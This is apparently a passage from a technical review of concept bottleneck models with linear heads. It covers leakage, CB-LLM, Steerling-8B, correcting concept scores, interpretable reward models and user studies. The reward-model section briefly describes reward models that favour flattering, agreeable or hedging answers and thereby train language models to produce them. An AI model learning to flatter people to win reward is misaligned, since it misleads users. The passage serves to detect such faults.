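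With a = 1, b = 2 and r = -0.6, the best weight is 1 - 1.2 = -0.2. When u is fixed, a higher c makes "yes" more likely, but the weight on c is negative because high values of c usually come with low values of u. If the noise also has variance 1, this classifier is right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for one that uses both concepts. If r is +0.6 instead, the missing concept reinforces the known one, so the weight is 2.2 and the classifier is right 77 per cent of the time.

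"Frustration" is a contradiction among three concepts. In photographs of gulls and terns, white upperparts tend to occur with both a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern, but the shape and the wing pattern don't tend to occur together. If the wing pattern is missing from the list of concepts, a network that learns to use it will distort the relation between white upperparts and a gull-like shape.

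In 600 simulated datasets, frustration made jointly trained bottlenecks less accurate, both on the task and in their scores for the known concepts. A black-box network did about equally well whether the missing concepts opposed the known ones or reinforced them, so frustration had not made the task itself harder.

Parisini and colleagues also propose a way to detect frustration without knowing the missing concept. They compare the directions of the named units with directions from a sparse autoencoder, giving most weight to the feature changes that affect a black-box network's answer. The measure was higher when they left out the third concept than when they included it, both on the gulls and terns and on sarcastic headlines. The evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.049 in each case from ten rounds of cross-validation. They also already knew which concept was missing in both tasks.

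### The case for some leakage

The main defence of leakage also starts from incomplete concept lists. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a list complete if the image X adds almost no information about the label Y once the concepts C are known, or I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. Few real lists meet this condition, because labels are expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept that a future task will need. Lists from language models don't solve the problem either, since the networks built on them are usually still less accurate than opaque ones.

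On the bird photographs, shortening the concept list hurt independently trained bottlenecks more than those whose training lets label information into the scores. Some leakage is therefore needed for accuracy when the list is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the network also responds properly to corrections, and proposes to ensure this by training the network to predict the label well when all its concepts are set to their true values. The paper reports that networks trained this way can use leakage without losing accuracy or the benefit of corrections.

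Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the claim that leakage makes a network uninterpretable, arguing that it can't be tested until someone defines "uninterpretable" and that even a network without leakage can't fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list of concepts. The second argument has some merit, because in the example with the missing concept, the weight changed sign although nothing had leaked.

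Leakage changes what a concept's score means as well as how the head weighs it. A test with corrected concepts doesn't detect the change in meaning, because it replaces the network's scores with true values, whereas a user who reads a list of contributions sees the uncorrected scores. A network could pass the test even if its "black wing" score relies on gloss. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage is benign, but add that you have to know where the extra information comes from to judge whether it is.

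Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't dispute that leakage can be dangerous when a network meets unfamiliar images. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues had already found that leading concept-based networks have a weakness in how they respond to corrected concepts on such images. The leaked part of a score was learned from the training images, so it may be wrong on a different kind of image even when a person has supplied the right concepts.

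## Linear concept layers in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last layer is usually already linear. It has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary and turns the features at the current position into a logit for each one. If developers put a concept layer in front of it, each concept has a weight for every token. "Seafood", for example, might have a positive weight for "lobster" and a negative one for "tractor".

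A linear concept layer restricts a text generator much more than most image classifiers, because the generator chooses from a large vocabulary. A freely learned concept layer needs only one unit to match a linear probe that sorts reviews into good and bad. To match the output layer of a language model with 4,096 features and about 100,000 tokens, it needs 4,096 units, and a list of named concepts may not cover all 4,096 directions well enough. Developers of text generators have therefore added unnamed units or side channels, which a text classifier can do without.

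### Sorting texts into classes

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, adapted the label-free design from images to text. Their network, CB-LLM, has one version that classifies texts and another that generates them. They build the classifier in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews.
2. A sentence-embedding model, which turns any text into a vector, scores every training text against every concept by taking the dot product of their vectors.
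3. A correction sets a score to zero if it is negative, or if ChatGPT listed the concept for a different class from the text's own.
4. Training adjusts the backbone and the concept layer until the units' scores resemble the corrected scores. The similarity measure is the one from the label-free image network.
5. A ReLU removes negative scores, and a sparse linear head learns to predict the class from the rest.

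Sun and colleagues added the ReLU because a negative score could mean either that the concept is absent or that the text expresses its opposite. The ReLU sets negative scores to zero, so each nonzero contribution has the same sign as its weight.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, as the backbone.

| Network | Film reviews (2 classes) | Yelp reviews (2) | News (4) | Encyclopedia entries (14) |
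|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| CB-LLM without step 3 | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Bottleneck with concept labels from Llama 3 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, no concepts | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

The full method's accuracy is within 0.6 points of the fine-tuned network's on every dataset and higher on two. Much of this accuracy depends on step 3. Without that step, CB-LLM is less accurate than the bottleneck with labels from Llama 3 on three of the four datasets, although Sun and colleagues write that it does significantly better.

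Step 3 also uses the class labels. A concept that ChatGPT listed for negative reviews can have a positive target only on negative reviews, so its unit learns a lot about the class, as happened with the object-detector labels in VLG-CBM. CB-LLM's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the "overpriced" unit responds to complaints about prices.

In one of two surveys, online workers saw a concept together with the texts that scored highest on it, and rated from 1 to 5 how well they matched. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 and the bottleneck with labels from Llama 3 averaged 2.75, though the two tied at 3.47 on film reviews. The comparison was uneven because labelling with Llama 3 is slow, so the second network had labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset. The survey covered only the highest-scoring texts, so it couldn't show what else a unit responds to more weakly.

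In the other survey, workers compared two explanations of a prediction, each listing the concepts that contributed most. They preferred CB-LLM's explanation in 50 per cent of cases and the other in about 29 per cent. Sun and colleagues call this a test of "contribution faithfulness", but the workers could judge only whether the reasons sounded sensible, and CB-LLM's contributions are exact by construction.

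### Generating text

For the version that generates text, Sun and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the backbone and the datasets' class labels as concepts. The network for news has only four concepts: world, sport, business and technology. They therefore placed a second, unnamed layer beside the concept layer, and the last layer takes input from both.

With this side channel, the last layer can learn to ignore the named concepts. To discourage that, Sun and colleagues used adversarial training. They trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed layer's output, while training the unnamed layer to make the classifier's predictions no better than chance. They discarded the classifier after training.

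They tested the result by setting one concept's score to 100 and the others to 0, generating 100 tokens without a prompt, and using a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when the original Llama 3 assigns the text a higher probability. Lower values mean more fluent text.

| Measure | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News | Encyclopedia entries |
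|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the chosen class, with adversarial training (%) | 82 | 95 | 85 | 76 |
| Texts in the chosen class, without it (%) | 57 | 69 | 52 | 21 |
| Perplexity, with adversarial training | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity, fine-tuned Llama 3 without concepts | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

Adversarial training made the concepts much more effective at steering the text, but barely changed how accurately they detected an existing text's topic. On encyclopedia entries, detection accuracy was above 99 per cent with or without adversarial training. A unit can therefore detect a concept almost perfectly even when the output hardly depends on that unit.

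Sun and colleagues consider the differences in perplexity minor because broken text can reach about 500, but perplexity doubles on the Yelp reviews. The concepts also explain little about why the model chooses a particular word. Four concept scores can supply at most four of the directions needed to choose among tens of thousands of tokens. A user can see that a story is about sport, but the choice of "goalkeeper" over "referee" depends mostly on the unnamed layer.

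### Rebuilding the features from concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, uses a much larger concept list. Guide Labs sells this technology through its product Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in the results, and most of the published figures are its own.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the design. Each concept has a score between 0 and 1 and a learned vector as long as the features. The model multiplies each vector by its score, adds up the results, and passes the sum to the last layer in place of the original features z:

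z' = Σ c_i K_i + Σ u_j U_j + r

The first sum covers 33,732 known concepts, with scores c_i and vectors K_i. These concepts have names, and training fits their scores to labels. The second sum covers 101,196 unknown concepts, with scores u_j and vectors U_j, which the model learns without labels. The residual r = z - Σ c_i K_i - Σ u_j U_j is the part of z that the two sums do not reproduce.

If w_y is the last layer's row of weights for token y, the token's logit is

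y-logit = Σ c_i (K_i · w_y) + Σ u_j (U_j · w_y) + r · w_y

The weight of a known concept for a token is the dot product K_i · w_y. The concept scores come from small networks that end in a sigmoid, so they are not linear in the features.

Suppose a model has two features, one known concept, "music", and one unknown concept. For some text, the features are (3, 1). "Music" has a score of 0.8 and the vector (2.5, 0), so it contributes (2, 0). The unknown concept has a score of 0.5 and the vector (0, 2), so it contributes (0, 1). This leaves a residual of (1, 0). The last layer's weights are (2, 1) for "guitar" and (1, 3) for "violin".

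| Part | Vector supplied | Adds to "guitar" | Adds to "violin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Music" | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Unknown concept | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Residual | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 7 | 6 |

The model gives "guitar" a higher logit than "violin", and the concept "music" contributes more than half of the "guitar" logit. But "music" adds only 2 more to "guitar" than to "violin", and the unknown concept adds 2 more to "violin" than to "guitar". These differences cancel, so the residual determines which of the two words has the higher logit.

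The residual makes up any difference, so the total z' always equals the original features z, and deleting the whole concept module from the finished model would not change any prediction. An intervention works only if the residual stays at its old value. Raising "music" to 1 then lifts the logit for "guitar" to 8 and the logit for "violin" to 6.5. If the program recalculated the residual after the change, the residual would shrink to (0.5, 0) and the logits would return to 7 and 6.

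The residual was added to the published design later. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, a post on the company's website, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) rebuilt the features from the known and unknown concepts alone. They wrote that "every prediction must go through concepts" and that this reduced performance by a small, constant amount.

The company's later experiments suggest a greater loss of accuracy. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing the residual lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, from about 36 to 31 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. Guide Labs therefore kept the residual but randomly dropped some of it during training to make the model rely more on the concepts. Barbiero, whom the company thanks for feedback on its paper, classifies Steerling-8B as a residual model.

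### Training data and benchmark scores

Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters, 4 per cent of them in the concept module. Guide Labs trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, then on another 150 billion tokens with more mathematics and code.

To label this much text, the company built a system called Atlas. A language model first wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages. Atlas grouped similar tags into clusters, discarded incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller network then learned to assign the resulting concepts and labelled the whole training collection. Its labels identify the concepts in a passage but not the words where they occur.

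The table compares average scores, in per cent, with those of ordinary models of similar size. The first column covers seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The second covers six tests taken after further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
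| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the base version is within about 10 per cent of the average for the comparison models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The instruction-tuned version is about 26 per cent below the average for its comparison models. The comparison models date from 2023 to early 2025, so they are also far from the current best.

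These scores can't show how much the concept module reduces performance, because the models also differ in training data, computing power and method. Guide Labs ran a better test on smaller models by training the same networks with and without the module. It found that the module changed the rate of improvement only slightly, and concluded that the performance loss does not grow with scale.

However, the runs with and without the module overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, whereas Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²². The company had no 8-billion-parameter model without the module for comparison, so it reached its conclusion by extrapolating over a several-hundred-fold increase in computation.

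### How much of a prediction has a name

Guide Labs measures how much of a prediction comes from concepts. For each predicted token, it takes the absolute sizes of the parts of the logit that come from known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual, then divides the sum of the first two by the sum of all three. This share averaged 87.6 per cent for the base version and 89.3 per cent for the instruction-tuned one, leaving 12.4 and 10.7 per cent for the residual.

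The measure combines the known and unknown parts, so it doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute on their own. In the toy example, concepts account for 71 per cent (5/7) of the logit for "guitar", but the named concept accounts for 57 per cent.

Absolute values can also make the concepts look more influential than they are. If the known part were +5, the unknown part -5 and the residual +1, the concepts would receive a 91 per cent share, although their contributions cancel and the residual supplies the entire logit. A large share of one logit also does not imply a large share in the choice between tokens, as in the earlier example of "guitar" and "violin".

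To save memory, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* represents the vectors of its 101,196 unknown concepts as the product of two smaller matrices with rank 256, so together they span at most 256 of the 4,096 dimensions. Training does not tie these concepts to any meaning, though people can try to name them afterwards by looking at the tokens they make more likely. The contributions of the unknown concepts and the residual are as exact as those of the known concepts, but this does not make either of them readable.

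An unknown concept may also carry information that a known concept already expresses. Guide Labs penalises linear dependence between the known and unknown concepts, but the measured dependence rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning. In the instruction-tuned version, which is meant for users, a known concept's contribution is therefore less likely to include everything the model encodes about its subject.

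There is some evidence that Atlas's concept names fit the text they label. Guide Labs showed people the words most typical of passages with a given Atlas label and asked how well various names fitted those words. Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 or less for names of similar concepts. The study covered 34 concepts and tested the names against the labelled text, before any language model had learned the concepts.

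A language model rated how well the tokens that each known concept in the trained model favours most match the concept's name. The ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5 for the base version and 3.81 after instruction tuning. They are evidence of how a concept affects the output, but a concept could favour the right words and still become active in the wrong passages.

The company's measure of concept detection adds little information because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one passage. The company reports an average error of 0.002 over all of them. In a check on held-out text, the labelling network assigned about eight concepts per passage. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability for every passage would have an error of about 0.0023.

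Guide Labs doesn't claim that the entire model is understandable, and it acknowledges that leakage is possible. For example, a unit named "sports" could also encode gender.

### One token at a time

The sum of contributions is exact only for the logits at a single position in a single pass through the model. Each token the model generates becomes part of the input to the transformer, the opaque network that computes the features, and can change every later concept score non-linearly.

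Suppose a story begins "At the lake he picked up his" and a user raises the score for "music". This could favour "bass", since a bass is an instrument. But the transformer then processes "bass" together with "lake" and might continue with fishing. The positive weight would correctly describe the effect on the next word, but the story would contain less music. The weights in the last layer therefore don't show whether raising a concept's score will make the whole story more or less about that concept.

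Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model trained to fill in masked tokens, so it does not write strictly from left to right. It starts from a block of 64 masks and, in the company's benchmark runs, fills one position per pass, beginning with the one it predicts with the most confidence. The explanation for a word can therefore depend on words that come after it in the text, and it applies only to the pass in which the model chose that word.

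To explain a passage, Guide Labs adds up each concept's contributions to the tokens in it. This total omits a concept's indirect influence on later words through the earlier words it changes. To trace the prompt's influence, the company uses integrated gradients, a general method that averages the slope of a logit while gradually replacing masks with the real words. This method takes the transformer's computation into account, but each result applies only to one text and does not reduce the transformer to readable weights.

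### An independent test

Steerling-8B did poorly in its first outside test. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 400 descriptions of patients and messages from them, 144 of which doctors had classified as hazardous. Steerling-8B detected 51 of the hazards (35 per cent). Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model of similar size, detected 65 (45 per cent) and raised fewer false alarms.

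They then tried to correct the mistakes through the concept layer, using the 132 hazards in the cases written by a doctor. For each case, they changed the scores of the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard. Setting these scores to zero worked best of the fixed settings they tried. It corrected 17 of the 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of the 47 the model had originally recognised. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and lost 29, and the difference was not statistically significant.

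Suppressing concepts associated with a hazard worked better than activating them, which is odd. Chance may explain some of the changes, because the original answers were sampled randomly and could have differed if the same question had been repeated. The test also predates the August 2026 paper by five months, so its results may not apply to the instruction-tuned version.

Guide Labs had more success with a different method and an easier goal. It added a concept's vector to the features in many layers of the transformer, and a language model scored how strongly the resulting text expressed the concept. For the model as it stood after its main training run, the average score rose from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2. The goal was easier because a model can mention a subject without reaching a correct medical judgement about it, which is what Basu and colleagues tested. Basu and colleagues'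 result doesn't contradict the formula for a single logit, but it is evidence against assuming that exact control over one logit gives useful control over a whole answer.

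## What people can do with a linear concept layer

Concept layers have three main uses. A person can correct a single prediction, a developer can look for faults in the network and repair them, and someone facing a decision can treat the concepts as advice. The evidence and the need for a linear head differ between these uses.

### Correcting a prediction

When a person changes a concept score from c_j to c_j', a linear head changes the logit of class a by

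w_aj (c_j' - c_j)

and every other contribution stays the same. The effects of several corrections add up, and their order makes no difference to the final result. A user can also work out how large a correction would have to be to change the answer. If class B leads class A by 3, and the concept's weight is 2 higher for A than for B, the score must rise by more than 1.5.

Interventions need only a concept layer, since a network with a non-linear head can recompute its output as easily as one with a linear head. But a linear head makes the effect of corrections easy to predict, while with a non-linear head the user has to try each combination to learn its effect.

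Koh and colleagues ran the first systematic experiments in 2020, using a simulated expert who always supplied the true value of a concept. On the knee x-rays, they replaced concepts in a fixed order chosen on separate data. Replacing two of the ten reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. The independently trained network gained the most from having all ten replaced, because its head had learned from true concept values.

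Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the x-ray network's non-linear head with a linear one, and they could not explain why. Radiologists may combine the clinical variables into a grade in a way that a weighted sum only approximates. This misfit may hardly matter while the concept scores are noisy, but it would limit accuracy once corrections make them exact.

When the bird network's linear head takes raw concept scores as input, no score naturally means "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of a concept's training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent", so their choice of percentiles partly determined the size of each correction. They also corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, because a person can judge them at a glance. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups of corrections, because they picked the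 groups at random. They call the results optimistic because the simulated expert made no mistakes and the simulation treated all birds of a species as having the same attributes.

Later work has made corrections more reliable in simulations. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty that limits how much information the concept scores can carry. Accuracy then rose with each further group of corrected concepts. Networks with yes-or-no scores also became accurate after many corrections, but gained much less from the first few.

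### When a correction makes things worse

A correction can fail even if the person is right about the concept. Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray network with very little weight on the concept labels. Replacing its scores with the true values slightly increased the error, because its head had learned to use the scores differently from the true values.

Correcting a concept score can turn a right answer into a wrong one if the score also carries other information. For example, the "black wing" score c, which also rises with gloss, is 0.7 for crows and 0.9 for grackles. A linear head could tell the two apart by making the grackle logit exceed the crow logit by 10c - 8. For a crow, this difference is 7 - 8 = -1, so the network correctly answers "crow". If a user sees that the wing is plainly black and raises the score to 1, the difference becomes +2 and the answer changes to "grackle". Kalampalikis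 and colleagues point out that a human edit puts only the intended information into the score, so it removes any other information the head was using.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses this to test networks trained on true concept labels. It compares a network's accuracy when using its own concept scores to its accuracy when all those scores are replaced with the true values. If accuracy is lower with the true values, the head has been relying on something other than the concepts.

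Even without leakage, near-duplicate concepts cause problems when a user corrects only one of them. In the earlier example, "striped" and "has stripes" had weights of -100 and +100. Raising only "striped" by 0.1 lowers the logit by 10, although the user has just confirmed that the animal has stripes. Correcting related concepts together, as with the wing colours, reduces this risk.

Errors in the concept scores can also cancel, so correcting only one score can make a right prediction wrong. Suppose the true scores in the toy network are c1 = 4 and c2 = 2, so the right output is 2 × 4 - 2 = 6. If the network scores them as 5 and 4, the output is still 10 - 4 = 6. Correcting only c1 changes the output to 8 - 4 = 4, and correcting c2 as well brings it back to 6.

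In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied how often incomplete corrections do harm. Their networks had a side channel, which stayed fixed during corrections. On the bird photographs, they drew 80 different lists of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss ever rose above its starting value.

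Espinosa Zarlenga proposed training a network to predict well when all its concepts have their true values. In a test of this training, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the loss on average, but 91.2 per cent of the correction orders were harmful at some point. Adding a penalty for each correction that increased the loss reduced this to 51.4 per cent, and task accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent.

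The 91.2 per cent figure overstates the harm because it counts even tiny rises. The largest rise averaged 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it. Harm increased as the concept list left out more of what the task needs. With an incomplete list, the head relies on combinations of concept scores and side-channel values, and a correction changes only the concept scores.

Unfamiliar images add to the problem, because a correction may put the concept layer into a state unlike any in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed a network called MixCEM to avoid this. In two-dimensional maps of its concept layer, corrected images stayed close to the training images, which they think may explain why corrections work better in MixCEM.

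### Finding and repairing faults

Editing a weight changes every prediction in which that concept is active, whereas correcting a score changes only one prediction. If a developer adds 0.1 to a weight in a linear head, the class's logit for each image rises by 0.1 times that image's score for the concept. A non-linear head has no single weight to edit like this, so this use depends on a linear head, or at least one that keeps the concepts' effects separate.

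Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) tried such edits on ImageNet in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, the later version of the paper with the electric ray. Their network finds 3,000 concept directions in the features of a trained classifier and measures how closely each image matches them. It keeps the 42 strongest matches and sets the rest to zero. This selection is non-linear, but the head is linear and sparse. By comparison, a label-free network uses about 4,200 concepts per image, too many for anyone to inspect.

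For each of three misclassified photographs, the researchers gave GPT-4o the image, its five most important concepts, and their contributions to the right and wrong classes. They asked it to propose weight changes that would fix the mistake without affecting other images. Some of its proposals were too strong and caused new errors, so the researchers used the training images to search for the best fraction of each change. For a tench that the network had misclassified as an eel, GPT-4o proposed adding 0.125 to one weight for "tench". The search halved this increase and rejected both proposals to lower a weight for the wrong class.

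The edits corrected the classification of all three photographs and left overall accuracy at 79.32 or 79.33 per cent. The net gains were zero, three and two correct answers across ImageNet's 50,000 test images. These three chosen examples show that precise edits are possible, but not that people can find and remove a fault that affects many images, such as reliance on a misleading background.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that gives some evidence that people can identify which concepts are worth removing from a network. The images had changed since training, so that different concepts now occurred together. Participants looked at examples and predictions and chose which concepts to remove. Their choices worked better than random removal and almost as well as retraining.

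### Seeing what a reward model rewards

Reward models are a natural place to look for faults. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and it then scores a language model's responses. Training pushes the language model towards responses with high scores, so if the reward model has learned to favour long or flattering answers, the language model will learn to produce them.

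With a linear head, the reward is r = Σ w_j c_j. The standard formula for the probability that people prefer a response with scores c to one with scores c' is

σ(r - r') = σ(Σ w_j (c_j - c_j'))

where σ is the sigmoid. With only one output, a positive weight always means that more of the concept makes a response more likely to win, if the other scores stay fixed.

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk et al., 2025) presents a reward model built on ten named concepts, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and verbosity. GPT-4o supplied the labels by judging which of two responses was better on each concept. The reward is a weighted sum of the concept scores, but a second network computes new weights for each prompt, so the linear head is not fixed. Varying the weights makes sense because length may be welcome in a story but annoying in a yes-or-no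 answer. As with LICEM, however, a user can read the weights for only one prompt at a time.

Their experiments compared rules for choosing which concept labels to request next. The best rule was to request the labels expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. With this rule, concept accuracy rose faster than with random requests, while accuracy at predicting preferences was about the same. This reduces the labelling needed to build such a model, but the results leave open whether anyone could use its weights to detect a fault.

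Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use a fixed linear head. They cut a Llama 3 model off halfway, pass the features of the response's last token through a sparse autoencoder, and train one weight for each of the autoencoder's units. GPT-4o then names the units from texts that activate them. The weights have the signs one would hope for, positive for "ethical considerations" and "calculations and programming" and negative for "harmful actions and advice". But the names are loose. For example, the unit called "derogatory and offensive" also responds to a mild joke about nationalities in a bar.

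To test control, the researchers multiplied the weight of the unit most closely associated with safe responses by a constant. Rewards for good responses to safety-related prompts rose clearly, while those for all other responses hardly changed. The rise follows from the arithmetic whenever the unit is active. The lack of much change in the other rewards is more informative, because it suggests that the unit is rarely active for those responses. However, that group combined bad responses to safety prompts with responses to every other kind of prompt, so it could hide a change in the bad responses to safety prompts. The researchers also did not train a language model on the altered rewards.

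Despite its linear head, the largest version of this reward model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of agreement with human preferences. The best ordinary reward model of about 8 billion parameters in the comparison scored 71.8. The largest version scored 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced its trained autoencoder.

Developers don't need a concept layer to detect that a model rewards agreement. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, finds a concept's direction in an ordinary model's features and measures how the reward changes when it adds that direction. In the Skywork model, the reward rose steadily with "agreement" and with "hedging". In another model, ArmoRM, the effects were about a hundredth as large, and no single concept direction matched the reward well. A built-in concept layer would still be easier to edit.

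### Helping a person decide

Simulated corrections assume a person who notices every mistake and knows the truth. Surveys, such as those for CB-LLM, mostly ask which explanation people prefer. In a survey by Schrodi and colleagues, people strongly preferred explanations from the researchers' own network to those of the label-free design. Few studies have measured whether concepts help people make better decisions.

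Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They recruited members of the public for two tasks. After exclusions, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 decided which of two species of sparrow a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items and received no feedback. The network was right on eight of the ten, close to its normal accuracy.

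Both networks used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the sparrows. The concept layer was nonlinear because each concept's classifier had a curved boundary, but the head was linear. Concept scores ranged from -1 to 1. Clicking a concept replaced its score with the opposite extreme, so a score of -0.5 became 1 and the logit changed by 1.5 times that concept's weight.

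The researchers randomly assigned participants to four levels of support. The table gives the percentage of items they classified correctly.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| The network's answer | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and concepts that users can change | 83 | 83 |

For the emails, all three kinds of support helped, with no significant difference between them. For the sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, but neither was significantly better than the network's answer alone. Showing the concepts or letting people change them therefore produced no clear overall gain over the answer alone in either task.

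Some results within these averages suggest a benefit. When the network was wrong about an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only its answer. People were also more likely to change concepts that the network had detected wrongly. On the sparrows, they changed 33 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the correctly detected ones.

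About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Without them, this group's accuracy on the sparrows rises to 86 per cent, which is just significantly better than with the answer alone (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues base much of their favourable conclusion on this comparison. But it removes the least active people from only one of the two groups, so part of the difference may come from motivation. They fairly point out that the same exclusion made no difference for the emails, but motivation may matter more in the bird task, which many participants found hard to attend to.

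Seeing the concepts did not make people trust the network more. People who had changed concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the answer to agree that the network would outperform a novice. This may be a reasonable reaction to seeing its mistakes.

Furby and colleagues, who used non-linear heads, found even less benefit from interventions. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a network that was right on seven of them. Those who changed concepts were right 78.6 per cent of the time, and those who did not were right 78.0 per cent of the time. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the network's answer.

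In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a network that suggested moves. Seeing the network's concepts, such as the value of the player's hand, raised the accuracy of their choices from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent with a good network and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent with a worse one. Being able to change the concepts brought no significant further gain, but it made people agree with the network more often, sometimes when they shouldn't have. With only 13 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

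In both experiments, people's changes often made the concept scores more accurate but not the network's answers. Furby and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between how people and the network use the concepts. They also describe an earlier document recommendation system in which users' edits improved accuracy by 20 to 47 per cent. Users may do better there because the concepts describe what they want, which they know first-hand.

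None of these results shows that a linear head helps people decide. The blackjack players benefited from concepts even though the model's head was non-linear. Bogani and colleagues used a linear head, but their interface showed each concept as a blue or grey box without its weight, so participants could learn a concept's effect only by clicking. With six concepts, the interface could have shown the exact contributions beside the boxes, and testing that version on a fifth group of participants would have shown whether the contributions help.
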